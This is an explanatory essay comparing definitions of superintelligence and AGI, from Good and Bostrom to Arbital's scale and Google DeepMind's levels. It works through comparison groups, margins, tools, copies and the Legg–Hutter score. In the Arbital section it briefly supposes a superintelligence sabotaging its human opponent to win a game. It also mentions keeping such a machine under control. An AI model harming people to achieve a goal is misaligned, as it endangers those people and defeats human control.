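# Definitions of Superintelligence: Better Than Any Human or Better Than Most?

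## What it means to be better than humans: four comparisons

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human intellectual ability across a wide range of tasks, but the term does not specify which humans to compare it with. A model that outscores an ordinary adult on almost every test may still score below the best specialist in most fields, so two people can agree on all its results and disagree on whether it is superintelligent.

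Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related term, sets a lower bar of roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks. Like superintelligence (ASI), it leaves open which humans are the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, uses the median human instead. It also raises the question that any definition of superintelligence has to answer: "compared to which humans?"

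Besides the comparison group, a definition must specify breadth, meaning how many kinds of task the comparison covers, and margin, meaning how far ahead the system has to be. It must also set the conditions: whether the people may use tools, how long they get, and whether "the AI" means one running copy of a model or every copy its owner can afford to run. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of general intelligence is undefined until someone states the set of tasks, their weights, the scoring method and the resource budget. On this view, "human level" cannot replace these details because people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools to provide a fixed standard.

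Some cases don't need a standard that strict. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives chess as an easy case. The average serious player has a rating of about 1,500, the best human 2,837 and the best programs about 3,700, so the programs are better than any group of people chosen for comparison. Reading X-rays is a harder case. In 2017 the developers of CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia, compared it with four radiologists, and it did better than three of them. It was therefore better than more than 99 percent of humanity, since hardly anyone is a radiologist, but better than only perhaps three quarters of radiologists.

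### The comparisons in symbols

Write a(t) for the AI's score on task t, and hᵢ(t) for the score of person i on the same task. Most definitions in use then come down to one of these:

| Comparison | What the AI must do | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Median-outpacing | Score above the middle person on nearly every task | a(t) > medianᵢ hᵢ(t), for nearly every t |
| Individual-outpacing, overall | Have a higher total than every single person | Σₜ a(t) > Σₜ hᵢ(t), for every i |
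| Individual-outpacing, task by task | Score above the best person on nearly every task | a(t) > maxᵢ hᵢ(t), for nearly every t |
| Collective-outpacing | Score above the best coordinated group on nearly every task | a(t) > g(t), for nearly every t |

Here g(t) is the best coordinated group's score on task t. Genewein and colleagues take this to be the most that a large group recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, through either its best individual or a team of the ideal size. So g(t) is never lower than maxᵢ hᵢ(t), because a group that gains nothing from teamwork can still give the task to its best member.

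A small example separates the four. Ana, Ben, Chen and an AI each take three tests.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 40 | 50 | 185 |
| Ben | 45 | 90 | 55 | 190 |
| Chen | 60 | 60 | 85 | 205 |
| Median person on the task | 60 | 60 | 55 | |
| Best person on the task | 95 | 90 | 85 | 270 |
| AI | 80 | 75 | 70 | 225 |

The AI scores above the median on all three tasks, and its total is 20 points higher than the next-highest total. But Ana beats it on the first task, Ben on the second and Chen on the third. If the three cooperate simply by giving each task to whoever does it best, they score 270 and beat the AI by 45 points. The AI is therefore "better than any individual" if that means having a higher total than each person, but not if it means outscoring everyone on a given task, which it fails to do on all three.

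Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of machines that design better machines, uses the overall reading. He assumes a measure that assigns every system one intelligence value, which lets him speak of AI that is "more intelligent than the most intelligent human". He calls this a simplifying assumption. It leaves out the weights that a total needs. If the third test counts three times, Chen has 375 points and the AI has 365, so the AI no longer beats everybody, even though all the answers are the same.

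Comparing an AI with the best human at each task avoids having to weight the tasks, but the AI must then beat a composite of thousands of specialists rather than any real person. AI Impacts (2022), a research group, observes that no single human brain can match every other human brain on all tasks; only the whole population, taken together, can. Gwern explains in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* that the person who ranks first on one measure rarely ranks first on a second, even when the two are closely related, and that the same person ranking first on both becomes less likely as the number of people grows.

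Comparing an AI with the median person on each task can also give a different result from comparing totals. An AI with scores of 61, 61 and 56 would be above the median on every task, but its total of 178 would be lower than each of the three people's totals. One with 100, 100 and 10 would have the highest total but fall far below the median on the third task. Real models tend towards this second pattern, an uneven profile that researchers often call jagged.

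### How far apart the comparisons lie

The bars are close together with three people but far apart with eight billion. If scores on a task follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), we can measure each bar in standard deviations (SD) above the median. The third column converts these to the IQ scale, where the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points.

| Bar | SD above the median | On an IQ-type scale | People above it, out of 8 billion |
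|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 100 | 4 billion |
| 90th percentile | 1.28 | 119 | 800 million |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 135 | 80 million |
| Expected best of 8 billion | about 6.4 | about 196 | none |

The last row is an expected value. If one could repeatedly draw eight billion scores from the curve, the highest score would average about 6.4. There is no exact general formula for this number, but Gwern gives a computed value of about 6.45 for ten billion draws, and a simple upper bound, √(2 ln n), gives 6.75 for eight billion. A system at the 99th percentile has therefore covered little more than a third of the distance between the median person and the best one.

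The normal tails are an assumption that no test of ordinary size can check at 6 SD, because a normal curve puts only about one person in a billion beyond that point. If the true tail is fatter, the best person is further above the mean than the table shows. A test with a maximum score has the opposite effect, because the strongest people all get the top mark.

Researchers can test only a sample of people, which matters most for definitions that refer to the best human. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI systems with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and attention. They mention the sample maximum as a possible bar but warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 people is expected to score 3.2 SD above the median, only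 half as far above it as the best of eight billion.

In practice, "best human" can mean the best of very few people. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems plan and interpret experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline, but guarantees only that at least two experts attempt each task. The experts are strong and come from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. But the better of two people drawn at random from a group is expected to score only 0.56 standard deviations above the group's average. A model that beats such a baseline has probably beaten a good expert, but may still be far below the best in the field.

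A person who reaches the median at every task is unusual. Half of all people are above the median on any one task, but if abilities were independent, only (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, would be above it on all ten of a set of ten tasks. The real share is larger because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of tasks correlated at 0.5, the share would be 1 in 11. A system that passed the median on all ten of the faculties that Burnell and colleagues list would therefore have done something that most people probably could not.

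The median also depends on who is sampled. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because many real situations call for knowledge that people acquire through schooling and in adulthood. Even that group has almost no skill at a task like reading X-rays, so passing its median there would mean very little.

### Breadth and margin

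Three of the four comparisons contain the words "nearly every task", and "nearly" is important because it allows exceptions. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical machine that far surpasses every human at everything except fine cooking. A definition without exceptions would not count this machine as superintelligent, even though it could still find cures for cancer or conquer the earth.

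A definition of superintelligence that allows exceptions needs a limit on how many. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, describes superintelligence as much better than the best humans at "virtually all cognitive tasks". A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that leaving "virtually" unspecified makes the definition useless, like a prediction of when spaceships will go "almost" at the speed of light, where 99 percent is much harder to reach than 98. Useless seems too strong, since the phrase rules out a system that fails at half of what people do. The objection is stronger for a system that fails at only a few tasks, because it is unclear whether that system qualifies. A percentage alone would not solve this, because the count depends on how one divides up the tasks. Cooking, for example, can be one item in fifty or a thousand separate recipes.

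No machine could outperform humans at every task, because people can already play some games, such as tic-tac-toe, perfectly. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, therefore requires that in every cognitive domain the system be either better than all humans "by a significant margin" or optimal. Arbital uses a separate label, weakly superhuman, for a machine that beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time.

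How large is a significant margin? *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) offers a formula. It sorts tasks into families and computes for each family F

m(F) = (q_A − q_H) / σ

where q_A is the AI's average score, q_H is that of a group of experts, and σ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. A family counts as won when m(F) reaches a threshold such as 2. The share of families won, written Γ, then measures breadth, and superintelligence requires a win in all of them, along with further conditions such as continuing self-improvement.

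This makes both choices explicit, but m(F) measures how sure one can be of a lead and is a poor measure of its size. Suppose the lead is half a point and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. Over 100 tasks, σ is 1 and m is 0.5, so the lead does not count as a win. Over 2,500 tasks, σ is 0.2 and m is 2.5, so the same lead does count.

Other writers require a margin large enough to notice without statistics. Chalmers reserves "superintelligence" for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, a vivid comparison, but one without a unit of measurement. The AI Futures Project requires the system's lead over the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

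Chess ratings can be used to test this rule. If the average serious player, rated 1,500, stands in for the median professional, the gap to the best human is 1,337 points. A program would then need a rating of 2,837 + 2 × 1,337 = 5,511, far above the 3,700 of today's engines. A player rated 2,500, the rating that the grandmaster title requires, is closer to what "professional" means in chess. With that player as the median, the gap shrinks to 337 points and the required rating falls to 3,511, which today's engines exceed. The margin, which looked like a separate choice, therefore also depends on the comparison group.

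### Tools, time and copies

A person's score depends on the resources they had. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same instructions and tools as the AI. In *TasteVal*, the experts had fixed limits on time and computing power. They were AI-assisted, with Opus 4.8 writing their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting the results of chemistry and biology tests, tells developers to state the baseline experts' areas of expertise and how much time they spent.

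Genewein and colleagues compare a system with humans who have ten years to work with the technology of 2010. If people had unlimited time and could use any technology they invented, they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it, so no system could outperform them.

Definitions of superintelligence differ on whether to include speed. Chalmers excludes it, because on his terms a system that becomes faster, with no other relevant change, has not become more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues include it, and expect a superintelligence to finish the same work in a tenth of the time or less.

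The comparison also depends on what counts as one AI. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on a version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which paid online participants averaged about 64 percent. According to *Superhuman isn't well specified*, o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times and chose among the answers, which cost about $3,000 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. One can say that o3 beat the average person, or that a thousand attempts by o3 beat a single attempt by the average person. Genewein and colleagues let a single superintelligence consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They measure it against large groups of human experts so that they don't have to say where one AI ends and a group of them begins.

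## Good and Bostrom: smarter than the cleverest individual

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is the task-by-task reading of "better than any individual". The machine must be far better than the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels.

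### Good's argument

Good used the definition in a short argument about what such a machine would lead to:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

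Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

There is a gap between steps 3 and 4, because a machine that designs better machines than people do may still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers fills it by arguing that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it cannot be better than the best machine people can design. If it is a better designer than they are, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.

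Write D(x) for the most intelligent machine that x can design, and assume that greater intelligence always brings greater skill at design. Let H be the human designers and M₁ the first machine that is more intelligent than they are. Then

D(M₁) > D(H) ≥ M₁

so M₁ can design a machine M₂ = D(M₁) that is more intelligent than M₁. By the same assumption D(M₂) > D(M₁) = M₂, which gives a still better machine M₃, and the series continues for as long as each machine does what it is capable of.

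The inequalities show that each machine is better than the one before, but not by how much. Suppose M₂ is 10 points above M₁ on some scale, M₃ is 5 points above M₂, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on its designer, but none reaches 20 points above M₁. An explosion needs gains that do not shrink like this. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for an explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

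### What the argument needs

Good's definition demands superiority at everything, which is far more than his argument needs. The argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that designed AI better than the best researchers but wrote bad poetry would start an intelligence explosion just as well. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* suggests that even a machine below human level might improve itself until it was superintelligent, if it had the ability and the motivation. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly allows that an explosion could begin with a system that is worse than people in most respects but especially good at programming and AI research.

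Good had set a lower standard in earlier work. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, required only a machine "good enough" to be used to design a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how engineers might get there. They would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. For a little more money, they could build "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to advance faster than ever after that, and his guess for the date was 1978. The machine that starts this process needs the aptitude of one very gifted person and an education, but it doesn't have to far surpass everybody.

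Outpacing the median person would not be enough for a machine to start a process in which machines design better machines. The median person cannot design an AI system at all, so a machine can beat that person at the task and still be useless at it. If the median person scores 0 out of 100 at AI design and the best researcher scores 90, a machine that scores 5 is above the median but will not produce a better machine than the researchers can. A machine with uneven abilities might score 95 and could then start the process, but comparing it with the median would not distinguish it from the machine that scores 5.

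Good's definition also has a weakness in the other direction. It compares the machine with one person at a time, but the designers in the argument usually work as a team. Bostrom wrote in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that it took about 400 engineers to produce a new computer chip in the late 1990s. A machine could be far better than each of those engineers and still design a worse chip than all 400 together. If the same is true of AI, D(M₁) may be lower than D(H), and the first step of the explosion fails. The argument therefore strictly requires a machine that outperforms the best team of AI designers, which is collective-outpacing in a single field.

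Many machines working together could meet this requirement. Good expected machines to communicate far faster than human committees, which rely on speech, and so to act as a single machine. He wrote in 1962 that if the links were tight enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine ...". Four hundred linked copies could then replace the 400 engineers, though the comparison would be with a group rather than with "any man".

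### From "the best human brains" to "humans"

In his 1998 paper, Bostrom kept Good's comparison with the most able people. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. His 2014 book has two definitions, the first of which leaves out the word "best".

| Text | Margin | Comparison group | Breadth |
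|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "far surpass" | "any man however clever" | "all the intellectual activities" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "much smarter" | "the best human brains" | "practically every field" |
| Bostrom, 2014, chapter 2 | "greatly exceeds" | "humans" | "virtually all domains of interest" |
| Bostrom, 2014, chapter 3 | "greatly outperform" | "the best current human minds" | "many very general cognitive domains" |

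Quoted alone, the chapter 2 definition could refer to typical humans, the best humans or all humans together. The rest of the book makes it fairly clear that Bostrom means the best humans. On the same page he describes an "engineering superintelligence" as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best current human minds in engineering, and chapter 3 uses the same comparison for superintelligence in general. He probably had not changed his mind since 1998. He offers the chapter 2 definition only tentatively, and describes the one in chapter 3 as still quite vague.

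Later authors compare superintelligence with different groups of people. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) report that Bostrom's book defines superintelligence as superiority to "humanity", although the fields they list are the three from his 1998 paper. Their own definition refers to "the best human brains", and they summarise *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, as predicting AI that is smarter than "the majority of humans". Their paper therefore contains three comparison groups, although they criticise writers for confusing AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence. Thorstad uses yet another group when he describes the hypothesis he is attacking, in which AI becomes "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human".

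The choice of comparison group may not matter much when the margin is as large as Thorstad's, since a machine a thousand times as intelligent as the average person would presumably surpass the best person too. Bostrom's "greatly" has a similar effect. Not specifying the group becomes a serious problem when people drop the margin and call a system superintelligent for being somewhat better than "humans", which may mean only the median person.

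### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms. One form, speed superintelligence, can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain) running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

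This definition does not specify whose intellect is sped up. A sped-up Einstein would be better than any living physicist, but a sped-up average person might not be. Bostrom raised a related doubt in a mailing-list post, *FAQ* (1998). He distinguished "weak" superintelligence, which is only faster than a human brain, from "strong" superintelligence, which is also qualitatively better. He wrote that speeding up a dog's brain, however much, would not make it equivalent to a human one. If some discoveries are similarly beyond the average person, however much time they have, a sped-up average mind will still do worse at them than the best human.

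Quality superintelligence, the successor to the "strong" kind, is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom says its intelligence is at least as superior to ours as ours is to that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He points out that numbers and organisation cannot explain the whole human advantage, because small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many abilities that large, orderly ant colonies lack. If a machine were as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees, it would not matter which person it was compared with.

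A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects into a system that vastly outperforms "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in 10 billion is a genius of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, about 700,000 such geniuses would be alive there at once. No one there has to be smarter than Einstein for MegaEarth to count as a superintelligence.

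In 1998 Bostrom wrote that organisations such as companies and the scientific community were not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he was treating firms, countries and humanity itself as systems with collective intelligence, though not yet enough of it to be superintelligent.

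A large chip company can already design chips that no individual could. If a group only had to beat the best individual across many fields, humanity as a whole would probably already be a superintelligence. Bostrom avoids this by requiring a group to vastly outperform every existing cognitive system, including today's organisations and humanity itself. A 50 percent larger world population would not be enough. His baseline is the early twenty-first century. He notes that by the standards of the Pleistocene, when the population was at most a thousandth of today's, modern humanity might come close to superintelligence.

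For AI, the result depends on what counts as a single system. Suppose one copy of a model is as good as a competent engineer, and 10,000 copies together outperform every individual engineer but not the best engineering firms. The 10,000 copies pass if they are treated as one mind and compared with the best individual engineer, but they fail if they are treated as a collective, because firms are existing cognitive systems too.

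Groups and fast individuals are also good at different things. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. Groups do best when they can split a task into parts and work on them separately, but even then they lose time communicating.

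One commenter on the notes doubts that MegaEarth would be so impressive. The commenter argues that genius-level work does not grow in proportion to population, since Europe in 1700 had fewer than 200 million people and still produced Newton. By the commenter's own unpublished count, the number of significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Another reader replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. Either poor organisation or a lack of easy discoveries could explain the decline. Better coordination could make a large population far more productive if the cause is poor organisation, but even a well-organised population would face harder problems if the easy discoveries are gone.

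### The Arbital scale

Bostrom's definitions leave little room between human level and superintelligence. Arbital's entry on the term, now on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, offers a finer scale that grades performance one domain at a time.

| Level | Performance in the domain |
|---|---|
| Infrahuman | Worse than most humans |
| Par-human | Similar to most humans, with some strengths and some weaknesses |
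| Weakly superhuman | Better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time |
| Strongly superhuman | Better than all humans by a significant margin |
| Optimal | As good as is possible |

Under Arbital's definition, a superintelligence must reach one of the top two levels of performance in every cognitive domain. One of these levels is "optimal", so perfect play is enough in tic-tac-toe, where a careful human player can always force a draw. Without that level, tic-tac-toe alone would rule out every possible machine. Good's definition has this problem if read literally, because it requires the machine to far surpass people at all intellectual activities.

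The result can change if one defines the domain more broadly. Arbital adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real-world game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent. It can only tie within the game itself, but it has many more options in the world around the board, where it could be strongly superhuman.

The scale has no level between par-human and weakly superhuman. A chess program rated 2,500 would fall in this gap. It is much better than par-human because it would beat almost everyone alive, but it is not weakly superhuman because it would usually lose to the world champion. Any system that matches a good professional in a field where most people have no training would fall in the same gap.

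Arbital cites Good's definition as the same concept under another name, but its own standard is stricter in requiring a superintelligence's estimates to be at least as good as those of "every human and human group". The system might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but no person or group should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10 percent too low. Good's definition does not require a machine to match groups, which can know things that even their cleverest members do not.

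## Google DeepMind: the median adult for AGI, expert collectives for superintelligence

Researchers at Google DeepMind have defined superintelligence in two ways. A 2023 paper requires it to outperform every individual person, while a 2026 report, which shares two authors with the paper, requires it to outperform large organisations of experts. Both define AGI by a median, but of different groups of people.

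### The levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI. One describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind and co-author of the paper, had helped to popularise this definition. Morris and colleagues objected that it leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?".

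They answered the question about people with percentiles:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online service where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
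| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The paper calls a general system at level 2 a "Competent AGI", one at level 3 an "Expert AGI", and one at level 5, the highest level, artificial superintelligence. Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until a later revision renamed it.

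A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it may perform far above that level on some. The language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall because they were only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. The rating excludes physical tasks but includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

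Morris and colleagues hesitate to specify what percentage of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. They also leave open whether the people AI is compared with may use tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, the useful comparison may be with a driver who has modern safety aids, since the car would replace that driver.

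The top level, level 5, compares a system with individual people one task at a time. The system must outperform every person, but by any margin, whereas Good's machine had to "far surpass" the cleverest person. The definition also covers tasks that no person can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or talking with animals, so a machine with even a little ability at these would outperform all humans.

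The gap between level 4 and level 5 can be large, even though it is only one percentile. If a million adults have a skill, 10,000 of them are above the 99th percentile, and a level 5 system has to outperform all of them.

Morris and colleagues associate Expert AGI with job losses across many industries, and think that most fears about human extinction become relevant at the Exceptional level as well as at superintelligence. They also match the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, to Exceptional AGI. By their reading, this is two levels above AGI under most other definitions.

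### Skilled in what?

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, this means adults who are literate and fluent in English. For reading X-rays, it means radiologists, so a program like CheXNet isn't compared with people who have never read an X-ray.

"Levels of AGI" does not specify how much skill a person needs to be included in the comparison group, and this can change an AI's level. Suppose that out of 10,000 adults, 1,000 can write a simple computer program, and 100 of those do it for a living. An AI that programs better than everyone except 60 of the professionals outperforms 94% of the people who can program, but only 40% of the professionals.

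| Compared with | People it beats | Share beaten | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 adults | 9,940 | 99.4% | Exceptional |
| The 1,000 who can program at all | 940 | 94% | Expert |
| The 100 professionals | 40 | 40% | Below Competent |

Literacy and fluency are a low requirement, similar to the middle row. For reading X-rays, the natural requirement is a medical specialty, which is closer to the last row. "Competent" can therefore mean as good as an ordinary literate adult on one task and as good as a practising doctor on another.

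Morris and colleagues do not always follow their own rule. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But most people cannot draw well, and placing it at the 90th percentile of skilled adults would require comparing it with people who can.

Taken strictly, even Competent AGI is a demanding standard. The system would have to read X-rays as well as the median radiologist, draft contracts as well as the median lawyer and translate as well as the median translator. No one can do all of this, so a system that is only average in each field would have a wider range of skills than any person.

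Genewein and colleagues seem to have a lower standard in mind. They describe AGI as "roughly as intelligent as a single human", explain this as median human level on most cognitive tasks, and equate it with Competent AGI. But the two standards agree only on tasks that nearly everyone can do. A system whose legal advice is better than the median person's but worse than the median lawyer's would pass on that task under the 2026 report's wording and fail under the 2023 paper's.

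### Why the bar for superintelligence is a group

For superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues require a system to outperform large collectives of human experts on "virtually all tasks and domains of human activity". This excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, because each is superhuman in only one domain. They say their definition resembles the top level of the 2023 scale, with large groups of experts in place of individuals.

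Google DeepMind's example of a large expert collective is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably do better than this group, which is about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. If the group had 20,000 people, they would do 200,000 person-years of work on the problem.

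They chose groups because an AI may itself be a group, such as many copies of one AGI. They estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.5, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", the useful work that the world's computers can do. If that continued, an organisation whose share of effective compute could run one copy of an AGI could run 10,000 copies with the same share four years later. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall by at least a factor of four each year. In less than seven years, 10,000 copies would then cost no more than one did at the start.

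The copies would also have an advantage over 10,000 new employees. A computer can copy an AI's memory along with its code, so every copy would start with everything the original had learned. If the bar is set at large groups, it matters much less whether these copies count as a single AI. Bostrom requires collective superintelligences to outperform existing organisations, but Genewein and colleagues apply a similar test to every system.

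However, ten thousand copies of a median person would not be ten thousand experts, and they might work together badly. Genewein and colleagues treat how to organise such collectives as a separate open question. Their comparison is also uneven, because it limits the number of people, their time and their technology, while the machine may run as millions of copies. An enormous and expensive system could pass even if no single copy were better than a good expert.

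Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but not above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. Such a system might never beat the best expert at anything, but no person is an expert in medicine, law and engineering at once. In the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Chen, an AI that tied with the best person on each test would score 270. That is 65 points more than Chen, the strongest individual, and the same as the three working together. Genewein and colleagues place such a system between AGI and superintelligence, and give it no name because their report does not need finer levels.

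The concession makes the two DeepMind scales difficult to match:

| What the system can do | On the 2023 scale | In the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the median person on most tasks | May be below Competent AGI | AGI |
| Performs at expert level on a broad range of tasks | Expert or Exceptional AGI | Arguably a form of superintelligence, but below the main bar |
| Beats every individual on nearly every task | Superintelligence | Below the main bar if large groups can still beat it |
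| Beats tens of thousands of coordinated experts on nearly every task | Superintelligence | Superintelligence |

The third row is the most awkward. A machine could be better than any individual mathematician at mathematics and any individual chemist at chemistry, and still fail the 2026 test because chemists together know more than it does.

### The moving target

People can do more as their tools, textbooks and training improve, so any standard based on people rises over time. Genewein and colleagues raise this as a difficulty for their own definitions.

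Write g(t, y) for the score of the best coordinated group on task t with the technology of year y, and a(t) for the AI's score as before. A group can always ignore a new tool, so g(t, y) does not fall as y increases. Now let y be the present year. The group's tools then include every AI system on the market, and the group can hand in that system's answer as its own. So

g(t, y) ≥ a(t)

on every task, and no system that people can use will ever count as superintelligent. By this standard even a chess engine is not superhuman, because a person with the same engine can play its moves.

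Fixing the technology at 2010 prevents the group from building a superintelligence of its own only if the group is also limited to ten years, which Genewein and colleagues consider too short to build one. Actual progress from 2010 to 2020 gives some support to their view. By 2020, researchers had developed GPT-3, a language model that was strong on many complex language tasks but unreliable at simple arithmetic.

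A fixed date has a drawback too. If a system in 2040 outperformed any group using the tools of 2010, but office workers in 2040 could match it with ordinary software, it would count as a superintelligence and yet be unremarkable to everyone alive. Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with people using 2010 tools, but they set the bar for AGI at the median performance of "today's humans".

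No one could run this experiment, because it would need tens of thousands of experts willing to spend a decade working with old computers. The nearest substitute is historical evidence. If an entire field worked on a problem throughout the 2010s without solving it, and a machine then solves it, it is reasonable to say that the machine outperformed the field on that task. But no large team has ever spent ten years on most of the tasks included in "virtually all tasks", so this evidence doesn't exist for them.

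### A score that needs no people

The target moves because it consists of people. Genewein and colleagues ground their definitions in a measure that has no people in it, the Legg–Hutter score, which Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2007. Both are also authors of the 2026 report. The score is the average reward that an agent would collect across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones:

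Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, a world with its own rules and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that world, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Two agents in three environments show how it works:

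| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Contribution to the score | | | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Agent A scores higher, although B is perfect in the most complicated environment. The real score adds up results from every computable environment in this way, including those where the agent must cooperate with others or the rules change over time.

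The calculation cannot be carried out because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program produces. Some of these run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones.

An agent called AIXI would have the highest possible weighted average score, though other agents could do better in some environments. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, starts with more confidence in the simpler ones, revises its confidence as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the best expected long-term reward. It is also incomputable, but real programs can approximate it from below. The brute-force versions need rapidly growing computing power for each equal gain in intelligence.

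The score has no special point at human level, and no one can compute where the median person falls on it. Genewein and colleagues therefore use it informally, to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum on which AGI and superintelligence lie a significant distance apart. They define the thresholds for each by comparison with people instead.

Another objection is that average performance over all computable worlds is not very relevant to a system that has to be useful in this one. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the score to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict restriction would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. It would also make the measure depend on human judgment again, because someone would have to decide which tasks are of human interest.

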